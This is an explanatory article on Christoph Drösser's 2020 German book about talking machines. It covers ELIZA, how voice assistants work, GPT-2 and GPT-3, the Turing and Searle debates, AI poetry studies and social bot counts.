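# Christoph Drösser's "Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden" (2020), a German popular book on talking machines

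## How the book came about and what it sets out to show

*Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden* ("When Things Talk to Us") is a short popular book in German by the science journalist Christoph Drösser about machines that use human language. Dudenverlag, a Berlin publisher best known for its dictionaries, released it on 12 October 2020 for 16 euros. Its subtitle translates as "On voice assistants, poetry-writing computers and social bots".

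All of these belong to natural language processing (NLP), the field of making computers handle human language, which Drösser also calls by the German word *Computerlinguistik*. A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is a program that takes spoken requests and answers or acts on them. Habscheid and colleagues list speech processing, NLP and information retrieval as its technical parts. The program has to recognise the words, work out what the speaker wants and find an answer before a synthetic voice can read it out. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person, usually in writing. A social bot is an automated account on a social network that may pass as a person. In the volume *Talk with the Bots* (2018), Hug and Pallaver trace the dubious reputation of social bots to political propaganda and public relations, where they spread messages automatically to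 sway opinion.

In the early decades of the field, programmers wrote the rules of grammar and meaning by hand, which is called the symbolic method. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections until the output is right often enough, so nobody writes the rules. Deep learning means doing this with many layers of units. A language model is a program, today a neural network, that assigns probabilities to words in context and can therefore produce text. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models from the American AI laboratory OpenAI, play a part in the making of the book.

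### The author and the commission

Drösser studied mathematics in Bonn and then, according to Worldcrunch's *Cristoph Drösser*, worked as a freelance writer for ten years before joining the science desk of *Die Zeit*, the Hamburg-based national weekly. His column on everyday myths, "Stimmt's?" ("Is it true?"), has run there since 1997. In 2004 he became the first editor-in-chief of the paper's new popular science magazine, *Zeit Wissen*, and he held the post until 2006. The sources disagree about how long he was at *Die Zeit*. Weltreporter's *Wissenschaft, Technik und Kultur aus San Francisco*, his profile at a network of German foreign correspondents, dates his time there from 1988 to 2015, while Worldcrunch and Hakai Magazine both give 18 years, which leaves more room for the ten years of freelancing.

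Drösser had written on technical subjects for lay readers long before this book. *Medium* magazine named him science journalist of the year in 2005. *Der Mathematikverführer* ("The Math Seducer") was a national bestseller in 2008, and the German Mathematical Association gave him its media prize the same year.

In 2014 Drösser spent seven weeks as journalist in residence at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. In his parting comments, which the institute printed in KITP's *Christoph Drösser*, he recalled a seminar where Edvard Moser presented the discovery of grid cells in rat brains. Drösser had missed why it mattered, and Moser won a Nobel Prize that year. He concluded that researchers talking to their peers can overwhelm a science journalist. He added that the stay had sped up a big decision he had been pondering for some time. That same year he moved to San Francisco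 to work freelance because, according to his Weltreporter profile, he could watch the digital transformation of the world from close up there. In 2017 he held a residency at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing.

The idea for the book came from the publisher, Dudenverlag. Drösser describes its origins in *When Things Talk to Us*, an English report for fellow members of the American science writers' association NASW, which he signed with the spelling Droesser. He explains that every German knows the Duden as the standard for spelling in schools and newsrooms, but that the publisher had started a sideline in nonfiction some years earlier. By autumn 2020, nonfiction had its own section in the publisher's trade catalogue (Duden 2020). In the autumn of 2018, Dudenverlag approached him through his agent, Heike Wilhelmi, and asked for "something about voice assistants and AI." He liked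 the idea of writing about computational linguistics for a publisher whose main business is language, but he wanted to cover more than the technology. He wrote a two-page proposal, which went through a couple of revisions before he began the book.

Drösser wrote the book in three months, starting just as San Francisco shut down in the first wave of the coronavirus. In the preface he calls the shutdown ideal, in principle, for someone who wants to withdraw and work alone, but his family was now at home too, including a nine-year-old son. He did most of the research online and held his interviews over Skype and Zoom. John Markoff, a friend and colleague who had followed Silicon Valley for more than 40 years, helped him reach some people in the industry. Most of the book's references were no more than two years old.

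Drösser deliberately left out machine translation, a large part of the field. He reasoned that it basically helps people converse with other people, and his subject was conversation between a person and a machine. The omission keeps the book to its theme, but translation is among the oldest tasks in NLP, and Drösser himself uses translation systems as his example of how hard it is to turn hand-written rules into working software.

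### "Already out of date"

Drösser opens the preface with an apology: "When you read this book, it is already out of date." He explains that natural language processing (NLP) is among the fastest-moving parts of artificial intelligence, and that its innovation cycles are shorter than the life of a printed book. For example, one day after he interviewed Miles Brundage of OpenAI about GPT-2, the company announced the successor, GPT-3, which Drösser describes as "even bigger, even crazier, even more powerful". He hurried some changes into the chapter, and expected that something newer would be out by the time the book reached the shops.

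So he offers the book as a snapshot of the technology in the summer of 2020. He also argues that a book gives him room to step back and describe developments that do not depend on single products or fashions, and he says he has tried to do this. The warning about age therefore applies more to the product names and performance figures than to the general judgements, and readers can fairly hold him to those judgements later. In the preface, for example, he writes that machines are about to pass the "intelligence test" that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Now known as the Turing test, it checks whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. He adds that research laboratories and the development departments of the big technology companies are now deciding what that future will look like.

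### Entities, not beings

The book's central idea is that people are entering into dialogue with something non-human for the first time in history. In the German text, Drösser writes of "non-human entities" and immediately adds that he does not want to say *Wesen*, the ordinary German word for beings or creatures. In the English report, he does use the word "beings", but in quotation marks: "we are faced with non-human 'beings' with which we can converse."

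The two versions are similar, since the quotation marks convey much of what the refusal does, though less firmly. Drösser also goes further in English by using the present tense when he tells his American colleagues, "We talk to them, and they talk back." He is more hesitant in the opening chapter, where he describes asking Siri to set a timer for 20 minutes, tell him how high Mount Everest is or transfer 100 euros to Peter, and admits that he still feels slightly silly doing it. He regards these as commands rather than conversation, and compares them to a parade ground, where an officer speaks, a subordinate acts and nobody expects a reply. He expects machines to answer more and more often in the future.

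Drösser then asks whether things really talk with us yet, as his title suggests. They are certainly designed to give that impression. Soft, deceptively lifelike voices, most of them female, have replaced the rasping robot voices of the past, and some even say "um" or "er". Listeners cannot help searching the tone for signs of a personality. Designers add to the effect with prepared replies that make the device seem witty, ironic or even sexy. Drösser describes these phrases as "learned by heart" and meant to suggest humanity, and says many users are happy to let themselves be seduced. He still considered real love stories between people and machines science fiction, citing the 2013 film *Her*, whose hero falls in love with his digital assistant.

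In the German text, the "first time in history" therefore refers to a dialogue with machines that was only beginning in 2020. According to Drösser, the machines' command of language had already improved greatly within a few years.

### What a German household could use in 2020

Most people did not have to buy anything to talk to a machine, because an assistant came with their phone or computer. Apple devices had Siri, Android phones had Google Assistant, Samsung phones had Bixby and Windows had Cortana. WIK (2019), a German research institute for communications, put the number of devices worldwide at a billion for Google Assistant and 100 million for Alexa. Smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with microphones and a built-in assistant, were made for the living room. They included Amazon's Echo, Google Home, Apple's HomePod and a German rival from Deutsche Telekom. The Echo Show and the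 Google Nest Hub also had a screen.

Drösser owned neither an Echo nor a Google Home. With one, he writes, he could also set the heating to 20 degrees or switch off the bathroom light by voice, "as twelve percent of Germans already do". He names no survey beside the figure, but it matches one in the Reuters Institute (2020) survey of news habits, which found that the use of smart speakers in Germany had risen from 7% to 12% in a year. If he took the figure from there, he slightly overstates the finding, because the institute counted use for any purpose, including only playing music.

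Other counts from those years vary widely. DW's *Voice assistants on the rise in Germany* (2018) reported that about 13% had a smart speaker, citing a study by the consultancy Deloitte and Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. *Germany Smart Speaker Adoption Closely Mirrors U.S. Pattern* (2021), from the trade site Voicebot, puts smart speaker adoption at 19.2% after about three years on the market and 25.8% after four, or some 18 million users by early 2021. For voice control of the home, Bitkom's *3 von 10 Deutschen haben ein smartes Zuhause* (2019) gives 31% of Germans with at least one smart-home product and 44% of those using a voice assistant to run it. Multiplying the two gives roughly 14% of the population. The same calculation with the figures in Bitkom's *Smart Home 2020* (2020), 37% and 52%, gives about 19%.

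Official statistics suggest a lower figure. The Federal Statistical Office's *Smart home technology used by 9% of the internet users* (2019) reports only 6 million users of smart-home technology, with or without voice control, among roughly 65 million internet users. Differences in what each survey counted as a smart home may explain part of the gap, and Bitkom represents an industry with an interest in high numbers. Twelve percent is a cautious figure for people who had a smart speaker and used it. It is less reliable for people who ran their heating and lights by voice, and could be too low or too high depending on which survey one trusts.

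Bitkom's *Beliebte Helfer* (2020) reports that in May 2020, 39% of German internet users gave spoken commands to a device at least now and then. Two thirds of these people often did so on a smartphone, compared with a quarter on a smart speaker. Their requests support the parade-ground comparison, since nearly all were orders or short questions with no follow-up. Of those who used an assistant, 79% had it play music or the radio, 74% controlled household devices, 40% asked for departure times and 36% started a web search. Only 7% dictated messages.

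### How the 160 pages are divided

Drösser begins with this everyday scene and only then goes back into history. The contents list has eight chapters between the preface, on page 6, and the appendix:

| Chapter | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Things learn to speak | Introduction | 9–14 |
| The dream of the talking machine | History of language technology | 15–30 |
| Chatty helpers | Chatbots | 31–49 |
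| From the rasping robot voice to realistic simulation | How to make machines speak | 50–64 |
| Voice assistants for every occasion | Siri, Alexa and the rest | 65–84 |
| Understanding without knowing | What statistical language analysis can and cannot do | 85–105 |
| Robot journalists and fake-news generators | The computer as author | 106–132 |
| Partner or tool | What people want from their voice assistants | 133–147 |
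| Appendix | | 148–160 |

According to Drösser's English report, the book goes from early attempts to build talking machines to the famous arguments about language and intelligence by Turing and the American philosopher John Searle, who denied that a program understands symbols just because it handles them correctly. It then moves quickly to deep learning and language models. Erxleben (2021), in *Wenn die Dinge mit uns reden*, a review for the German technology site Basic Thinking, adds that Drösser repeatedly interrupts the theory with interviews with specialists. The interview with Brundage is on page 116, in the chapter on machine authors.

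That chapter is the longest, at 27 pages, or about a fifth of the main text. It covers the technology that was moving fastest while he wrote, and he had to make his late changes there. Voice assistants, the publisher's original request, get 20 pages of their own and appear again in the last chapter. The subtitle mentions social bots, but no chapter is devoted to them.

Drösser ends the book with the data we will leave behind when we die. Our grandparents left few texts and pictures, he writes in a closing passage that Erxleben quotes, whereas we fill hard drives and cloud storage with photos, videos and messages every day. Our descendants will inherit an unsorted heap of data that no human could ever go through, but an artificial intelligence could. In the rest of the fantasy, as Erxleben describes it, the AI could learn to imitate a dead person's language and writing style, and give their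 face a life after death as an avatar. Anyone who talked to it would have to decide whether they were speaking with a thing or a person.

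## How the book explains machine language and where it sets the limits

Drösser bases his explanation on a comparison between two ways of learning a language. People who learn a foreign language at school or later in life memorise words and their meanings in their mother tongue, then the rules for word endings and for the order of subject, predicate and object. Children learn their first language without a grammar book and have an almost perfect command of it after five years at most.

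Early speech programs had to cut the stream of sound into single speech sounds, assemble these into words and check each word's grammatical function before they could work out the meaning. Drösser writes that this symbolic method required a lot of manual work from programmers and gave unsatisfying results. Machine learning relies less on abstract grammar and has the program learn from examples, as a child does.

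Drösser writes that neural networks let machines learn in a way similar to how people learn, and he tells readers to stress the word "similar". He adds that a neural computer is not a biological brain and that the networks are increasingly running into limits. He is still fascinated by what a technique based on very simple principles has achieved in a few years. He warns readers that they will repeatedly read that performance leapt once neural networks were introduced, because every branch of NLP now uses them.

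The comparison with a child is weakest on the number of words each learns from. Children are exposed to between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), or 10 to 35 million by their fifth birthday. BERT, a Google model from 2018, trained on a collection of 3.3 billion words, roughly 100 to 300 times as many. The BabyLM organisers set up their contest to test how much a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer, more than half of them from transcribed or scripted speech. A child manages with less than that, so the two ways of learning must differ greatly, even if they are called "similar".

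The idea of raising a machine like a child is also older than most of the hand-written rules. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to write a program that could hold a conversation. As a quicker method, he suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He had tried this on a small machine, using punishments and rewards, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, as people who train neural networks are today. In Drösser's account, rules came before learning because they produced working programs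 first.

### ELIZA and its keywords

The classic chatbot built from hand-written rules is ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that answered typed sentences. Weizenbaum (1966) presented it in *ELIZA* and said he wanted to explain away its apparent magic.

If the user types "It seems that you hate me," the program scans the sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a dictionary of keywords. It finds "you" and tries the templates filed under that word. One of them is (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits, and the template splits it into four parts, "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template has the reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program drops the first part, puts the third part where the 3 stands and types "What makes you think I hate you". It would repeat any other verb in the third position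 the same way, whatever the verb meant. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) compares such templates to simple regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use to find strings in a text.

If the user had left out "me", this template would have failed and the program would have tried the next one. The last template, (0 YOU 0), fits every sentence containing "you". Keywords also have ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, and responding to "I" would produce a dull "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind, so ELIZA could ask "Who in particular are you thinking of". His largest dictionary had about 50 keywords.

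When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA responds with an empty remark or with something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session, which she had mentioned near the start. The reply seems insightful, and Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychotherapist to encourage this impression. When a therapist says "Tell me about boats", people assume he already knows what boats are, so users credit the program with knowledge it lacks.

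ELIZA fits only half of Drösser's description of the symbolic method. A person wrote every rule, but the rules contain hardly any grammar and no word meanings. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who catches two words of a sentence and makes a sympathetic question out of the rest. His 1966 article describes an idealised version of the program. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of restoring the original code, found that the surviving version lacked several features in the article, including the stack that kept lower-ranked keywords in reserve.

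### How an assistant sets a timer

ELIZA typed its answers. A machine that speaks needs a synthetic voice, and the "rasping" ones that Drösser remembers came from programs that generated a buzz and shaped it by rules modelled on the throat and mouth. Engineers later recorded a speaker for many hours, cut the recordings into snippets and joined these into new sentences. The snippets sounded human, but the joins and the intonation often did not. The lifelike voices of the late 2010s came from neural networks trained on recordings and their transcripts, which generate the sound itself, including pauses and intonation. A synthesiser reads out whatever text it gets, which may be as fixed as a station announcement, so a more lifelike voice does not show that the machine understands more.

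A voice assistant does most of its work before that. Drösser's example, "Hey Siri, set a timer for 20 minutes", goes through a series of separate programs.

The first one detects only the wake word. According to Apple, the phone samples the sound 16,000 times a second and divides it into slices of a hundredth of a second. A small neural network takes about twenty slices at a time and estimates which of some twenty classes the sound belongs to. These classes cover the sounds in "Hey Siri", silence, and other speech. If high scores follow one another in the right order and the total passes a threshold, a larger network on the main processor checks the result. The phone also compares the voice with five samples that its owner recorded. After a near miss, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, because people tend to repeat themselves when they get no response.

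The phone then sends the recording, including the wake phrase, to Apple's servers. In the design Apple describes, the main speech recogniser there turns it into text. If the recogniser transcribes the phrase as "Hey Seriously" instead of "Hey Siri", the server puts the phone back to sleep.

Next, the assistant has to work out from the text what the user wants. *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022) divides this into two tasks: intent detection, which assigns the whole sentence to one intent from a fixed list, and slot filling, which labels the words that carry the details. In *Timers and Such* (2021), a collection of spoken commands for testing such systems, the list has four intents: setting a timer, setting an alarm, simple arithmetic and converting units. Drösser's sentence would get the intent SetTimer, with the value 20 in the slot for minutes. "Start a timer for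 20 minutes" gives the same result, so the user doesn't have to remember exact wording.

Once the system has the intent and the number, an ordinary clock program starts the countdown and the synthetic voice confirms it. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), a paper on a system for building voice assistants, describes the same sequence for the home. The word "kitchen" fills the slot for the room, and the system can respond by speaking or by switching on a lamp.

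This sequence is still in use. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) describes an assistant for driverless racing cars that has a wake word, a speech recogniser, a language model to identify the operator's intent, and a neural voice. The language model allows freer wording, but the output is still one command from a predefined set.

### Guessing the next word

An intent classifier picks from a list, while a language model has to handle any text. Developers usually train it to predict how a text continues. After "Set a timer for 20", for example, a model might give "minutes" a probability of 0.90, "seconds" 0.07, "hours" 0.02 and all other words together 0.01 (these figures are invented).

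During training, the program compares its guess with the word that actually follows, say "seconds". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, here −ln 0.07, or about 2.66. Training then changes the connection strengths slightly, so that "seconds" gets a probability of perhaps 0.08 in this context next time and the error falls to 2.53. Over billions of words, these small corrections produce a model that predicts well.

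The program writes by choosing the next word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating this with the longer text. The probability of a continuation of several words is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "minutes" has a probability of 0.90 after "Set a timer for 20", and "please" has a probability of 0.05 after "Set a timer for 20 minutes", then "minutes please" has a probability of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045.

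With this method, a model can pick up connections that nobody enters as rules, because they help it guess the next word. If the words "I'm holding a plank" come before the request, a good model should move much of the probability from "minutes" to "seconds", since few people hold that exercise for 20 minutes.

Three models, all since superseded, brought this approach to where it stood when Drösser was writing. The first, BERT, guesses in a different way. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in a text and trained the network to restore them from the words on both sides. The larger of their two versions had 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as the connection strengths), and the smaller had 110 million. Developers could then add a single output layer and train the model a little further for a particular job, such as classifying sentences or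 finding the answer to a question in a passage. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT. Erxleben counts BERT among the technologies that keep getting better at imitating human language, but its strength was analysing text. It was poorly suited to writing from left to right because it needed the words on both sides of a gap.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presents GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes from left to right. It was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more, and it could to some extent answer questions, summarise and translate without special training. OpenAI at first held back the full model for fear of misuse. It reported that a good sample took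 a few tries, and that even on familiar topics such as Brexit only about half the attempts were reasonable. Failures included repetition, abrupt changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water.

GPT-3 kept the principle but was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could also take on a new task from instructions or a few examples in the input, typically 10 to 100, with no further training. It could add three-digit numbers or use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition, but it did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

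GPT-3's developers were as cautious about limits as Drösser was that summer. Brown and colleagues noted that the model was trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and that its training treated every word as equally important. They thought prediction alone would probably "hit limits" and need to be combined with other methods, such as learning from human judgements or images.

### Turing's game and Searle's room

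Whether any of this counts as understanding depends on the standard one sets for machines. The book introduces the arguments of Turing and Searle, who set different standards.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to find out which is which. The messages are typed so that voice and appearance don't influence the decision. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In one sample exchange, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets a sum that is wrong by 100, as a person might.

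Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Guessing would give 50%, so his forecast still allowed the machine to be caught more often than not. He acknowledged a strong objection, that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. He answered that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Playing well can therefore count in a machine's favour, but losing proves little. Drösser puts the term "intelligence test" in quotation marks.

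Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that good answers do not prove understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and he can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. People outside call the incoming sheets questions and the outgoing ones answers. After some practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of them. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, Searle argues, so it does not understand Chinese either. He directed the argument at programs that answered questions about short stories, and wrote that it applied equally to ELIZA.

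Searle first discusses the systems reply. It grants that the man understands nothing, but holds that he is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

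That does not settle the question, because critics reply that the man who memorises the rules only runs the system and does not become it. They argue that a second mind, with its own memories and opinions, could exist in the same head (Cole 2024, *The Chinese Room Argument*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If asked in Chinese what it had for breakfast, the room would not describe Searle's breakfast. The dispute is over whether what the steps produce must lack understanding if the person carrying them out lacks it. Searle thinks it obviously must, while his critics point out that no single nerve cell understands English. The critics have the stronger argument here, but it shows only that the system might understand, not that it does.

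Drösser's chapter title "Verstehen, ohne zu wissen" ("Understanding without knowing") makes most sense as a position between Turing's and Searle's. If understanding means responding correctly to what someone wants, as in Turing's game, then an assistant understands the request for a timer without knowing what a minute feels like or why the person in the kitchen needs twenty minutes. Searle would reject even the word "understanding". He held that a programmed computer, like a car or an adding machine, understands nothing, however good its answers are.

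The second half of the title fits GPT-2's underwater fires well, since the sentences are well formed but describe something impossible. It fits GPT-3 less well. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in a large trivia test, with a few examples in its input and no reference works to consult. It therefore had quite a lot of knowledge in the everyday sense of having facts at one's disposal. However, it had no separate procedure for telling a fact from a likely continuation, so it produced true and false answers in the same way. A further dispute is whether knowledge of words also requires contact with the things they name.

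Drösser judged that the devices of 2020 took commands rather than conversing and had learned their wit by heart, a stricter verdict than the chapter title. The way assistants worked supports him. When a request matched an intent on the list, the assistant carried out an action. It answered a joke or a marriage proposal with a line that a designer had written in advance, much as Weizenbaum had written "What makes you think" for ELIZA. The verdict does not apply to GPT-3, which generated its replies word by word. But GPT-3 on its own could not set a timer, and Brown and colleagues themselves suggested that virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions.

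## Machine authors, social bots and the other risks the book names

Drösser's longest chapter, "Robot journalists and fake-news generators", is named after two different kinds of program. A robot journalist fills in sentences that a person wrote beforehand, much as ELIZA did. A fake-news generator, as the term was used in 2020, is a language model such as GPT-2.

### Templates and free text

In an invented example, a program's template for weather reports is "TOWN can expect up to NUMBER degrees on DAY", and a rule adds "Take an umbrella" if the chance of rain is above 60%. Given Bonn, 24 and Friday, the program writes "Bonn can expect up to 24 degrees on Friday." The output can only be wrong if the data or the rules are wrong. But the program needs a table of data, so publishers use such programs mainly for weather, sport and share prices, as Hoffmann (2020) explained in *Nicht besonders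 clever*, published in the weekly *Jungle World*. According to her, programs produced a third of Bloomberg's output, and two Stuttgart newspapers turned sensor readings into daily reports on fine dust. American publishers often labelled such texts, while German ones mostly did not.

Drösser told Hoffmann that most of a journalist's work is research and AI could help by searching data for relevant information. *Beyond Journalism* (2018), in the Luxembourg magazine *forum*, placed robots at the edge of the profession, where plain facts matter more than creativity. Hoffmann concluded that a machine could write neither clever commentary nor gripping reportage.

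That is true of templates, but it was already doubtful for language models. In August 2020, a student named Liam Porr used GPT-3 to write a blog post titled "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking". Unlike a template program, GPT-3 needed no table of data to write it. The post got more than 26,000 clicks and became the most popular on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. The forum paper *Maschinenpoetiken* (2021) found the post neither original nor polished, but granted that it struck a nerve.

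### Computers that write poetry

Before programmers began using neural networks to generate poetry in the 2010s, they had tried many other methods. *Automatic generation of creative text in Portuguese* lists several, including case-based reasoning, which adapts stored examples, and evolutionary algorithms, which vary drafts and keep the best.

The best-known reader study, Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), came out four years after the book. It tested whether people without expertise in poetry could tell AI-generated poems from human-written ones. According to Smithsonian magazine, each of 1,634 participants read ten poems, five by one famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. Participants were randomly assigned a poet, such as Chaucer, Dickinson or Plath. They were right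 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones.

In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on fourteen qualities and scored the machine's poems higher on some of them, including rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suspect that non-experts find the simpler machine poems easier to follow and mistake the difficulty of the human poems for machine-made nonsense.

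In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) objects to the quality of the poems. He may well be right, but that wouldn't make the experiment wrong, since readers can like banal verse. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, cites measurements in which machine poems had a poorer vocabulary and less variety than human ones.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) looks again at the 230 participants in the second experiment who had to guess the author after rating each poem. For each extra point they gave a poem for quality on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human, whoever had written it. Readers may have treated their own pleasure as evidence of a human author, or they may have formed a view of the author before rating the poem and rated it accordingly. The data cannot fully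 separate these two explanations.

Inexperience is probably not the whole explanation. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each judged three poems by established poets and three by a language model that had been through a poetry workshop. They judged the poets' work to be human 54% of the time and the model's 52% of the time. With only 150 judgements of each kind of poem, the study could have missed a real gap of ten points, but these readers were clearly not good at the task.

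### Why Drösser interviewed Miles Brundage

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps during 2019. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model in November. The company feared misuse, including fake news and other deceptive text, and wanted time between releases to look for signs of it.

Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI and was closely involved in the discussions about the release. He was the second author of the company's account of it, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). He was an obvious source for a chapter on fake-news generators because he could explain why a company would hold back a program that only wrote text.

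Outside researchers tested GPT-2 between releases. In a Cornell study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Another team showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model.

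Critics at the time called the fears overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later moved towards the view that it had been too cautious. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and traces it to an old belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) reports that Brundage, who had left by then, rejected this account. He wrote that none of the caution had rested on that belief, and that OpenAI now recommends the same step-by-step release it used for GPT-2.

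Brundage is more convincing about motives, since the staged release is on record. It is harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Nine quiet months could mean that the caution worked, or that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be of much use. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so it could not have kept the technique to itself for long. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, another OpenAI researcher at the time, looks back on the decision. Clark compares forecasting AI risks to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

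Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. By then, OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

### Could readers spot GPT-3's news articles?

GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, tested the fake-news worry directly. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the site newser.com and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. Each model first received three real news articles as examples. Around 80 Americans per model then saw either the real or the generated article under each title and chose one of five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine".

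| Source of the generated articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model, as a control | 86% |
| Smallest GPT-3 version | 76% |
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| Full GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 52% |
| Full GPT-3, articles of about 500 words | 52% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the figures leave out anyone who answered "I don't know". The control shows that the participants were paying attention. The most deceptive article was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12% judged it correctly.

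The participants judged style, and nobody measured whether they believed the articles or would have passed them on. Brown and colleagues point out that factual errors can give away a generated article, since the model had no information about the event beyond its headline. Looking up the story would therefore have worked better than studying the prose. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research, cites a study in which training people to spot machine prose helped little. They reached only about 55% accuracy even with instructions and examples.

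### How many social bots were there?

In *Talk with the Bots*, the media scholar Timo Kaerlein describes politicians' alarm, especially around elections, that unnoticed bots could sway whole debates. He adds that one reason even crude bots pass for people is that social networks reduce much of social life to likes, shares and short set phrases, which a simple program can produce as well as a person can.

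The alarm about social bots depended partly on unreliable counts. Many studies used Botometer, a program that scores how bot-like a Twitter account seems. In October 2020, the month Drösser's book came out, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser published a test of it on more than 4,000 accounts that they knew to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and changed over time. Two years later, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots and found no bots among them.

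Even a small error rate can greatly inflate such a count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 5% of the humans. It will report 595 bots, 495 of them human, which is almost six times the true number. OpenAI set such a high standard for detecting GPT-2's texts for much the same reason.

The critics showed that researchers had overcounted bots, but they didn't show that bots are harmless. Language models have since made bots more capable. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users learned of this only in April 2025, when the moderators made it public. A researcher had reviewed the comments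 before they were posted, so the accounts were not fully automatic, and the experiment doesn't show how common such accounts are. But the accounts argued with people for months without being exposed, which the bots of 2018 could hardly have done.

### Amazon, Google and the single answer

Erxleben reports that the book criticises the "duopoly" of Amazon and Google. The word fits smart speakers better than voice assistants in general, since every iPhone came with Apple's Siri. A smart speaker usually reads out one result instead of showing a list as a search page does, which gives the company behind the assistant unusual power to decide which shop, radio station or news source the user hears about. Both companies have a commercial interest in that choice, because Amazon runs its own shop and Google makes most of its money from advertising.

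This power to steer users has been worth less than it seemed in 2020. Business Insider reported in November 2022 that Alexa was losing billions. People mostly asked their speakers for music and timers, and companies gain little from steering a user who asks for a timer.

### Partner or tool

In the last chapter, Drösser asks whether people want their assistants to be partners or tools. People treat an assistant as a tool when they give it the kind of orders that he compared to a parade ground, but the soft voices and prepared jokes that he describes in the opening chapter suggest a partner. The risk is that people trust or confide in a device because of a character that a design team made up.

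Bovenschulte takes the worry further in *Digitale Lebensgefährten* (2019). He describes "digital companions", from chatbots and voice assistants to social robots, that can help people form and keep relationships but can also replace those relationships, which is what today's companion chatbots are sold to do.

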